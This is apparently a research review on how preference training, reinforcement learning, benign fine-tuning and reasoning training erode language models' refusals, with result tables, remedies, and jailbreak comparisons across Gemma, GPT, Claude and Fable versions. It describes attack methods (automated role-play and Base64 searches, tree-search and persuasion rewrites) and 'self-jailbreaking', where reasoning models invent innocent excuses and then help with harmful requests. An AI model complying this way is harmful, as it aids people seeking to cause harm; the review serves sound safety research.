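The web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests after SFT and about 57.3% after DPO, a refusal erosion of 32.2 points. The safety-text branch fell from 88.2% to about 64.2%, an erosion of 24.0 points. The researchers define protection as the difference between the two erosions, which is 8.2 points. Comparing only the final refusal rates would give a smaller advantage of 6.9 points, because the safety-text branch started 1.3 points lower.

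These figures are averages over three sets of harmful requests. The researchers had removed prompts that also appeared in the sources of the safety text.

| Test set | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

DPO reduced refusals far more than the choice of final data preserved them. Even the branch trained on safety text lost more than a quarter of its refusals, and a model that skipped the extra 500 million tokens lost 37.8 points. The loss was a side effect of preference data that rewarded helpful answers.

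In the other branches, mathematics and differently filtered web text did not protect refusal. Writing about AI behaviour did not protect it consistently, even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so copying such phrases probably does not explain the safety text's effect. The branch trained on synthetic educational text had gained little protection on AdvBench, but after DPO its refusal rate was not significantly different from that of the safety-text branch. The benefit may therefore not be unique to text about safety.

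Lu and colleagues seem to have trained most of the branches only once, since the three seeds varied only the later stages. Chang and colleagues found that models can vary considerably between pretraining runs, so some of the gap between two branches could be chance. Two further experiments make it unlikely that chance explains all of it. The team trained another branch on the safety text once instead of 2.3 times, and it kept most of the protection. The team also repeated the comparison on Pythia, a different family of models, where the web-text branch lost 25.3 points and the safety-text branch lost 10.5. That comparison is harder to interpret because the Pythia branches started further apart, at 84.3% and 79.6%.

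### The order of the data and the type of later training

In another experiment, two branches were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. The branch trained on the safety text last lost an average of 20.9 points of refusal during DPO, compared with 35.9 points for the branch trained on it first. Another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the benefit, so predicting how well a model's refusals will survive would require knowing the order of its training data as well as its contents.

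The effect appeared with reinforcement learning as well as DPO. Lu and colleagues trained the web-text and safety-text branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward that depended only on the arithmetic. The branches learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy respectively, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. On a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points respectively.

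When the team ran DPO on votes from visitors to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard instead of UltraFeedback, the model still refused less. The losses were smaller, at 9.1 and 6.8 points, perhaps because the Arena dataset was about a third of the size.

In all these cases, a developer who tested refusal after SFT but not again would have missed the loss, which is a reason to repeat the test after each later stage.

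### Why the effect disappears at 4 trillion tokens

The protection shrank when Lu and colleagues started from models that had already been trained on more data. They kept the final window at 500 million tokens and measured protection on all prompts, including those that overlapped with the safety text.

| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of earlier training | Protection |
|---|---|---|
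| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The result at 504 billion tokens is very uncertain because the standard deviation between seeds was 4.5 points. At 4 trillion tokens, the effect had disappeared, and the safety-text branch refused slightly less often than the web-text branch on two of the three test sets.

One explanation is that the window had become too small a part of the model's training. To test this, the researchers went back to the model with 49 billion tokens of earlier training and shortened the window. A window of 50 million tokens, or about 0.1% of the earlier training, still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million tokens had almost none.

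Longer training may also make refusal more stable, which would leave less for the safety text to protect. After DPO, the web-text branch that started from 4 trillion tokens still refused about 85% of harmful requests, compared with 57% for the branch that started from 49 billion. Separating the two explanations would require a window of about 40 billion tokens, or 1% of the run, at the end of a 4-trillion-token run, which Lu and colleagues did not try.

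The answer matters because developers use windows of that relative size. Olmo 3's midtraining stage used 100 billion tokens, or 1.7% of the about 5.9 trillion that came before it. If the window's effect depends on its share of training, the choice of midtraining data could affect how much refusal survives post-training. If longer training stabilizes refusal, the effect may be small in any model a company would release.

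The tests also don't establish whether the safety-text branch was safer. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", near the beginning. WildGuard gave the same result for 97–99% of answers, so the refusal counts are probably accurate for these requests, most of which were plainly worded. But when they used WildGuard to judge whether the answers were harmful, they found at most a weak difference between the two branches. The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests. It had kept a general tendency to refuse, which is less useful than being able to recognise harm.

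### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a study that chooses a pretraining recipe by its capability score and then tests whether it is less safe than the alternatives. Such a study would have to give every candidate the same safety training and use several pretraining runs per recipe, as Chang and colleagues' error figures show.

Their data, which come closest to an answer, show a correlation of −0.41 between average capability score and jailbreak failure rate across the 25 recipes. Recipes with higher capability scores tended to produce models that failed less often, so the correlation between capability and safety, ρ, is +0.41. Under the assumptions of the simple selection model, choosing the most capable of 25 such recipes would lower the expected failure rate by about 2.8 points compared with the average recipe.

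This evidence is weak. Chang and colleagues did not calculate an interval for the correlation. A standard formula gives roughly +0.02 to +0.69, but it assumes that the recipes are independent, and many of them are variants of the same few collections. The recipe with the 66% failure rate could also have distorted the result, although a rank correlation, which is less affected by extreme values, was slightly stronger at −0.48. Chang and colleagues reported the correlation only for WildGuard's labels, and the recipes differed less under the second grader.

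Lu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. After DPO, the web-text branch averaged 41.1% on four capability tests and the safety-text branch 40.2%, and there was already a gap at the end of SFT. A developer choosing by capability would have picked the web-text branch, which lost more of its refusal behavior during DPO. But this is a single pair of small models, and both scored close to chance (25%) on MMLU, one of the four tests.

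Other work suggests that adding safety data to pretraining need not lower capability scores. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found little loss of capability from adding safety data at various points, and perhaps a slight gain from adding it early. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which tries to shape a model's character during pretraining, compared five pretraining methods and found broadly similar capability scores before and after identical fine-tuning. Replacing that study's safety-focused fine-tuning mixture with an ordinary one changed capability by at most 3 points, but raised the attack success rate on every jailbreak test for the models with persona pretraining. Choosing among such similar candidates by capability would therefore not reliably select the safer ones.

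Researchers could run a first version of the missing experiment without training any new models, because Chang and colleagues have published a failure rate for every recipe and the capability scores are also available. Researchers could draw many random groups of, say, five recipes, pick the most capable recipe in each group using one pretraining run, and compare its failure rate with the group's average. This would estimate the effect of selection directly, and using many groups would make the result depend less on luck than looking up the failure rate of the single most capable recipe. The estimate would cover only 1-billion-parameter models with one set of safety examples.

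## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a finished chat model costs far less than pretraining one, so researchers have run many more experiments on how fine-tuning data affects refusal. Most of them study benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data that contains nothing harmful. A company might do this to adapt a model to medical questions or to make it better at mathematics.

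Two early papers shaped this work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that models refused fewer harmful requests after training on ordinary instruction data, which pairs everyday requests with helpful answers. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for the harmless examples that reduce safety most, by selecting those that affect a model's weights or internal activity in much the same way as openly harmful examples do. A common explanation since then has been that a few unusual examples cause most of the loss of safety.

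### How little harmless data it takes

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even without unusual examples, though such examples make the effect worse. They fine-tuned the chat models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen.

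The team then used the ranking method from He and colleagues to pick the 100 examples that should do the least damage to safety. Llama's attack success rate still reached 52.7% after fine-tuning on them, and 66.7% when a different ranking method was used to pick the examples. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the increase either. A version of Llama trained on about 10,000 additional refusal examples started with an attack success rate of 0%, which rose to 59.6% after fine-tuning on the 100 random examples.

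These runs changed all of the model's weights and damaged its capabilities, so a developer comparing benchmark scores would probably have rejected the resulting models. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows both methods on Llama, with scores on the knowledge test MMLU and the reading comprehension test BoolQ.

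| Fine-tuning | Attack success rate | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 72.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 86.2% |

The last row shows the one increase in attack success rate that a capability comparison could miss. The rate rose sevenfold, while MMLU fell by about three points and BoolQ rose by more than two. The same treatment barely affected Qwen, whose attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 9.1%.

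### Choosing fine-tuning settings by task accuracy

Guo and colleagues fixed their training settings in advance, whereas developers usually keep whichever settings do best on the task. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study from Canada's National Research Council, selected settings the same way developers do and then measured safety, so it is the closest published test of selection by capability score.

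The researchers used four chat models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one with LoRA on four tasks that have checkable answers:

- GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions
- Science10k, a set of science questions with written reasoning
- ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions that need only a letter as the answer
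- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage

For each model and task, they tried four LoRA configurations and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They kept the most accurate of these 20 checkpoints and gave it 1,840 harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew an answer labelled harmful by Llama Guard 3, an automatic safety grader.

| Model version | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
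|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Most accurate on GSM8k | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Most accurate on Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Most accurate on ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Most accurate on BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Task accuracy improved in all 16 cases. The share of harmful answers rose in 11 of them, but eight of those increases were under three percentage points.

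The two largest increases, for the Qwen models on ARC, are probably grading errors. After training on ARC or BoolQ, models often answered safety questions with a single letter or word. When the researchers asked one such model for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, it replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled the answer unsafe. For Qwen 4B, the checkpoints with the least coherent answers tended to have the highest harmfulness scores. For this reason, the researchers recommend measuring coherence alongside safety.

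The results for GSM8k and Science10k, which teach longer answers, are more reliable. Harmful answers became more common in four cases, by less than two points each, and less common in four. Choosing the most accurate checkpoint therefore did not consistently make the model less safe than the original.

This is partly because harmful answers usually became more common during the first pass or two through the data and then less common, while accuracy kept rising. A developer who chose by accuracy would usually take a late checkpoint, after safety had partly recovered. Among the later checkpoints of a single run, capability and safety may therefore be positively correlated. The researchers do not know why safety recovers.

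Selecting checkpoints by accuracy still produced a less safe model than selecting them by safety. The study repeated the experiment with SafeLoRA and reported both the most accurate and the safest checkpoint. SafeLoRA uses the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's weights as a guide to where safety training is stored, and adjusts fine-tuning changes that point too far away from that difference.

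On average across the 16 cases, the most accurate checkpoint was 3.4 points more accurate than the safest one and gave 1.8 more harmful answers per 100 prompts. Some of that safety gap is due to chance, because the researchers picked the safest checkpoint from many noisy scores. In some cases, though, a developer could have avoided a large share of the harmful answers by giving up a little accuracy. For Llama 8B on ARC, giving up 2.8 points of accuracy reduced harmful answers from 5.2% to 1.8%.

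Whether fine-tuning made a model look safer or less safe also depended on the test and the grader. After training on GSM8k, Llama 8B looked much safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench, but less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. When Llama 1B was trained on Alpaca, one grader's scores showed harmful answers becoming less common between the first and last passes through the data, while another's showed the model complying with more of the requests.

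These changes are far smaller than the rise from 6% to 45% that Guo and colleagues saw with LoRA. The training data may account for much of the difference, since Alpaca trains a model to help with almost anything, whereas these four tasks are narrow. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to weaken refusal. The studies also used different harmful prompts and graders. The Canadian study also kept the learning rate fixed, so it did not test the setting most likely to create a real trade-off between accuracy and safety.

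### Training models to reason

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers often make them by training an existing model on problems in mathematics, science or code. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared several openly available reasoning models with their starting models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The attack success rate was below 5% for the starting models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models.

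The increase appeared in models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, whether the developers had used SFT, reinforcement learning or both. One series, s1.1, was trained on only about 1,000 problems. The figures include some mildly harmful answers, because the researchers set a threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). Reasoning training does not always have this effect, since the Olmo 3 reasoning models became safer during reinforcement learning.

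Yong and Bach noticed that the models often made up an innocent reason for the user's request. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model suggested in its reasoning that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then helped. The researchers call this self-jailbreaking. It appeared in 20–60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so the rest must have other causes.

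To see what happens inside a model, the researchers identified two directions in its internal activity. Activity along one direction increases when the model is inclined to comply with a request, and activity along the other increases when it treats a request as harmful. They then studied s1.1 7B in several steps:

- They measured compliance at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On harmful requests it was strongly negative in the starting model and strongly positive in s1.1, so training on science problems had already made the model more willing to help.
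- They followed both measures through the chain of thought. In 102 cases that they had labelled by hand, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised compliance by an average of 3.1 units and lowered perceived harm by 2.9.
- They had the model rewrite each of those sentences until it no longer contained an excuse. The rewritten sentences changed the measures by only −0.2 and 0.1, which suggests that the excuse itself had caused the shift.
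- They artificially increased perceived harm just after the excuse, and the model refused more often.

When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models to classify the harmful StrongREJECT prompts as safe or unsafe, the models still answered correctly 95–99% of the time.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a failure that occurs later, at the end of the chain of thought. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity at any token to estimate how likely the model is to refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, the estimate rose as the model worked through a harmful request and stayed high until the last few tokens, where fixed markers close the chain of thought. It then dropped sharply, and the model complied. Models with better safety scores showed little or no drop.

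The team traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads were making the model less likely to refuse at the point where the drop occurred. Switching off about 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. Cutting the chain of thought short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

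However, Yin and colleagues compared different released models, not one model before and after reasoning training, so they cannot say whether that training caused the drop. The probe was also trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. In that case, the high estimate during the chain of thought would show only that the model recognised the harm, as Yong and Bach also found.

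### How a model can recognise harm and still comply

Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation for models without a chain of thought. In their account, a model's middle layers represent a request as harmful, and its last layers turn that representation into a refusal, a step they call routing. Benign fine-tuning disrupts routing but leaves the representation mostly intact.

Three kinds of measurement support this. The first translated each layer's activity into the words it favoured. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger. The second tested how sensitive the model's answers were to small changes in its weights. In part of the last layer, this sensitivity increased by a factor of 11.2 for refusals but only 1.2 for answers to science questions. The third copied the last layer's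 activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal.

That last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model computes its next word directly from the activity of its final layer. Copying this activity would transfer almost all of the safe model's behaviour wherever the damage had occurred. The word signals and the sensitivity measurements support the explanation better, though neither proves that the last layers cause the loss.

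Zhang and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The model's internal activity for harmful prompts remained clearly separate from its activity for harmless ones, and activity along a compliance direction rose much more than activity along a direction for perceived harm.

The accounts therefore agree that a model can keep its knowledge of what is harmful but no longer reliably act on it. Capability tests miss the change partly because most of the model's knowledge remains in place. The accounts differ on where the failure happens. Yong and Bach found that compliance had already increased before the model wrote anything, and that the model's excuses increased it further. Yin and colleagues place the failure at the last tokens of the chain of thought, while Guo and colleagues place it in the last layers of the network, which process every token. More than one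 of these could be true of the same model.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) describes more extensive damage, in which the internal patterns associated with refusal themselves shift and weaken. But the training data in that analysis was ten harmful examples, so the finding may not apply to benign fine-tuning.

### Mixing harmless examples with refusals

If ordinary data makes a model more compliant, a developer can counteract this by adding examples of refusals, but choosing how many is difficult. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned each of five Arabic-capable models on different mixtures of helpful answers and refusals, then measured how often the models refused 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts.

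Training on refusals alone made all five models refuse more than 80% of the harmless prompts within 30 training steps. Training on mixtures worked much better, as the results for the two Arabic-centred models, ALLaM and Fanar, show. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Helpful answers / refusals in the mixture | ALLaM | Fanar |
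|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.4 / 86.2 | 28.8 / 74.7 |
| 70 / 30 | 28.1 / 94.7 | not tested |
| 75 / 25 | 27.7 / 94.4 | 14.9 / 88.2 |
| 80 / 20 | 25.8 / 94.7 | 13.3 / 86.8 |
| 85 / 15 | 24.1 / 94.3 | 13.9 / 86.0 |
| 90 / 10 | 24.3 / 94.8 | 11.3 / 84.1 |
| 95 / 5 | 17.7 / 92.4 | 8.6 / 79.0 |

Even when refusals made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data, both models refused more harmful prompts than before. A developer who wanted to please users would probably choose that mixture for both models, because it gives the fewest needless refusals. ALLaM's refusal rate on harmful prompts would then be 2.3 percentage points lower than with the 70/30 mixture, and Fanar's would be 9.2 points lower than with the 75/25 mixture.

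Choosing among ALLaM's saved checkpoints involved a similar tradeoff. During training on the 70/30 mixture, its refusal of harmless prompts fell from 39.9% at step 50 to 19.5% at step 200, but its refusal of harmful prompts also fell, from 98.2% to 92.4%. Llama 3 8B's refusal of harmless prompts instead rose from 35.1% to 37.1% between its first and last checkpoints, while its refusal of harmful prompts barely changed (96.7% to 96.4%).

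Zbib and colleagues warn against treating the table as a measure of the ratio's effect, because the mixtures differed in number of examples and amount of training, and most were run with a single random seed. Human reviewers also checked 44 responses to harmful prompts in which the model had not effectively refused. Only 25 were harmful, and the others were partial refusals, safe redirections or confused replies.

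The team then tried to reduce over-refusal with DPO, using pairs that favoured a helpful answer over a refusal for harmless prompts. An equal number of pairs favoured refusing harmful prompts. Even so, three of the four models the team could test directly became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, before and after DPO | Harmful prompts refused, before and after DPO |
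|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 16.5% → 16.3% | 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22.6% → 17.9% | 92.8% → 86.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.6% → 13.7% | 92.4% → 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% → 31.3% | 92.8% → 96.2% |

Training against over-refusal can therefore also reduce refusals of harmful requests. ALLaM had the worst outcome, because its refusal rate fell four points on harmful requests and barely fell on harmless ones. Llama moved in the opposite direction on both measures, so a developer cannot assume that a method that worked on one model will have the same effect on another.

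### Answer format, identity and role-play

The style of harmless data can matter as much as its subject. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on datasets about medicine, programming, science and Singaporean culture. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out examples from the same dataset, another common way to choose a model without looking at safety. They then asked each model 5,000 plainly worded harmful questions and 5,000 disguised ones.

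The medical data raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers the most, from 4.4% to 15.3% for plain questions and from 36.7% to 95.8% for disguised questions. The Singapore data slightly reduced both rates. Li and colleagues noticed that the answers in the Singapore data used headings and bullet points, so they had another language model rewrite the other datasets in that style without changing the meaning.

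| Training data for Llama 3 | Plain questions, original format | Plain questions, new format | Disguised questions, original format | Disguised questions, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15.3% | 4.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% |
| Programming | 4.3% | 2.7% | 73.4% | 36.7% |
| Science | 3.7% | 1.5% | 57.3% | 32.2% |

The new format also helped in most of the tests on the other two models, Mistral and Qwen 2. But the formatting may not be the only cause, because the language model that rewrote the answers had been through safety training, and its phrasing may also have helped to preserve refusal.

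Statements about identity had an even larger effect. Thousands of answers in the Singapore data contained phrases such as "as an AI". The researchers changed the answers to a plainer format and trained Llama 3 with and without these phrases. Removing the phrases raised the model's rate of harmful answers to plain questions from 3.1% to 39.3%. The effect was smaller on Mistral (from 24.0% to 38.0%) and Qwen 2 (from 4.3% to 5.8%).

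The medical data included an instruction to act as a medical professional. When the researchers removed this instruction from the reformatted data, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers to disguised questions fell from 70.3% to 45.7%. Adding a tour-guide role to the Singapore data made Llama 3 less safe but sometimes made Mistral and Qwen 2 safer.

A developer tidying a dataset could easily make these changes for other reasons. Phrases such as "as an AI" make answers longer and can annoy users, and Li and colleagues advise against using too many. Deleting them could both improve preference scores and weaken refusal.

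### Whether quality filters protect refusal

Developers usually filter fine-tuning data before using it, but toxicity filters look for harmful content, and the damaging examples contain none. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that such examples can escape these filters entirely.

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter of this kind by having Llama Guard rank the examples in Alpaca and in Dolly, another instruction dataset. They trained three models on the 1,000 examples it rated safest and, for comparison, on 1,000 random examples. With Dolly, all three models were less safe after training on the filtered examples than on the random ones. Llama 3, for example, gave harmful answers to 66.8% of the requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark after training on the filtered examples, compared with 37.0% after training on random ones. With Alpaca, filtering made two of the three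 models safer and made almost no difference to the third.

Li and colleagues had five reward models score the quality of every answer in the medical dataset. Models trained on the 4,000 highest-scoring examples were always safer than models trained on the 4,000 lowest-scoring ones, which suggests that filtering for quality can help. But the reward models often disagreed about which examples were best, and the amount of safety preserved depended on which reward model the researchers used.

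The same reward models were much less useful for choosing between two versions of an answer. On the programming data, four of the five usually preferred the original answer to the reformatted one. Fine-tuning on the original answers raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers to disguised questions from 36.7% to 73.4%, while fine-tuning on the reformatted ones left it unchanged. A developer who kept the higher-scoring version of each answer would mostly have kept the version that weakened refusal.

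### Remedies and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues developed DataShield, a filter for finding training examples that make a model more compliant. It starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The difference between the model's average internal activity on the two sets of answers gives a compliance direction. The filter then scores each training answer by estimating how far it would move the model along that direction from its current behaviour. A developer can discard the highest-scoring examples before training.

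The researchers removed the highest-scoring fifth of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. The figures are attack success rates on DirectHarm4.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 examples | Highest-scoring fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
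| Qwen 2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

The filter improved safety every time, but only Llama 3 fine-tuned on Alpaca came close to its original safety. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that even the least damaging examples weaken refusal. The developer also loses a fifth of the data to filtering. Because open-ended questions with long answers are the riskiest, that fifth is likely to include many of the examples that teach a model to write full answers.

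Other remedies keep all the data and restrict how training can change the model. LoRA itself gives some protection, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments that protection weakened as the amount of data grew. SafeLoRA lowered the accuracy of the two Llama models in the Canadian study in nearly every case. On Science10k, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama 1B scored 47.4%, compared with 55.4% with ordinary LoRA. The results for Qwen were less consistent. On GSM8k, SafeLoRA made Qwen 8B both more accurate and safer. On Science10k, its most accurate checkpoint was less accurate than ordinary LoRA's and gave harmful answers to 9.7% of prompts, compared with 5.7% for ordinary LoRA.

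RefusalGuard, Asif and Amiri's method, trains small modules that edit a model's internal activity without changing its weights. It first locates the patterns of activity associated with refusal in the original model. During training, it penalizes any edit that changes those patterns, so the model learns the new task mainly through other activity. Asif and Amiri report attack success rates comparable to the original model's and "competitive" task performance. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, and the finished model must run with the modules attached. It may also limit learning on tasks that depend on the protected patterns.

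Adding safety examples is simpler, and very few are often enough. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the roughly 1,000 problems used to train s1.1 7B. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on their safety benchmarks and did as well as before on mathematics and science. It still wrote excuses for the user in about 37% of the cases where its final answer was safe, but no longer acted on them.

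Yin and colleagues compared small and large amounts of safety data on two reasoning models. They used their probe to search a collection of about 40,000 examples and select the 700 with the largest drop in predicted refusal.

| Safety data | Attack success rate, 8B model | Attack success rate, 7B model | MMLU-Pro, 8B model | MMLU-Pro, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
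| 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 3.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |
| Full collection | 2.5% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |

The 700 examples provided most of the safety benefit and lowered MMLU-Pro scores by one point or less. The full collection improved safety somewhat more but lowered scores by two to two and a half points. If candidates' scores were close, a developer choosing by MMLU-Pro alone could reject either of the safer versions.

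The timing of the safety data also matters. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training a model on about 10,000 refusal examples did not stop later fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples from undoing most of the protection. Ten safety examples added after the fine-tuning brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples. This repair usually had little effect on capability, although in one case the BoolQ score fell by 10.6 points. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests, so a developer who repairs a model this way also needs to test it on harmless requests.

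## Outside comparisons of successive model versions

Outsiders who have given the same tests to old and new versions of released models report both regressions and improvements, sometimes for the same pair of models.

### Newer models that are easier to jailbreak

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compares four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. Mitra ran the weights directly, so the results describe the models without the filters a service might add.

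An automated search produced the attacks, starting from the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, and combining them with strategies such as role-play and encodings such as Base64. The search sorted attacks into 288 slots by strategy, encoding and type of harm, then repeatedly altered them and saved the best one found for each slot. A small language model graded the answers, and an attack succeeded if the grader labelled the answer both harmful and not a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of saved attacks that succeeded. It measures how many kinds of attack work after the search has refined them, which is a much harsher test than sending ordinary harmful requests.

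Mitra ran the search three times on each model, with different random seeds, and also sent the 400 original requests without any search.

| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, mean of three searches | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation between searches | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Saved attacks that drew any non-refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
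| Original requests that succeeded | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

All three searches on Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. However, with three results per model, a comparison of two models cannot give a p-value below 0.10, because two of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three separate the groups completely. Mitra therefore does not claim statistical significance. The last row of the table is firmer evidence of a regression. About 45 of the 400 original requests succeeded against Gemma 3 and about 21 against Gemma 2, a gap of roughly three standard errors. Both results depend on the grader, and a larger model confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful labels it checked.

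Mitra also replayed the attacks saved from each generation on the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded. The rate is probably low because each search tries about 10,000 attacks on one model and keeps those that work best on it, so many of the saved attacks exploit that model's quirks. The weak points also changed between generations. Attacks involving cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% of the time on Gemma 4.

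This makes old attacks a poor test of a new model. The Gemma 2 attacks had a success rate of 19.0% on Gemma 2 and below 7% on Gemma 3, but a fresh search for attacks on Gemma 3 gave a success rate of 33.7%. A developer who only replayed the old attacks might have concluded that the new model was safer.

The first version of Mitra's paper counted every non-refusal as a success, which made old attacks look far more effective than they were. Between 44% and 46% of the attacks replayed on Gemma 3 avoided a refusal, but most of the resulting answers were harmless. The search contributed to this by giving partial credit for relevant answers that contained nothing harmful. Counting non-refusals overstated harmful successes by a factor of two to three on the model the search had targeted, and by a factor of six to sixteen on the other generations. The four models ranked in the same order under either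 count.

Nicola Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, found a similar rise and fall in Anthropic's models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests using two kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacker model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's answers. In persuasion, it rewrites the request once, for example as a question from a researcher. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five grader models judged the answer harmful.

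| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, both attacks | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, success when the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, success when the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Each model faced 15,652 attempts, so chance explains very little of these differences. Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from returning nothing to almost half of the attempts. Under persuasion, it was also safer than the other two models when it did reply.

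The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped about equally with both methods, whereas most of the rise was in persuasion. But a persuasion attack is a single message written without feedback, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacker model writes. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many graders must confirm a success. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 is the less safe of the two.

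### Different results for text and images

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used people instead of models to write the attacks and judge the answers. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half text-only and half combining text with an image. The researchers sent the prompts to four models and later to a newer model from each of the same companies. Raters scored how harmful each answer was, producing 82,256 ratings.

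| Old and new model | Text only | With an image | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% | 9% → 19% |
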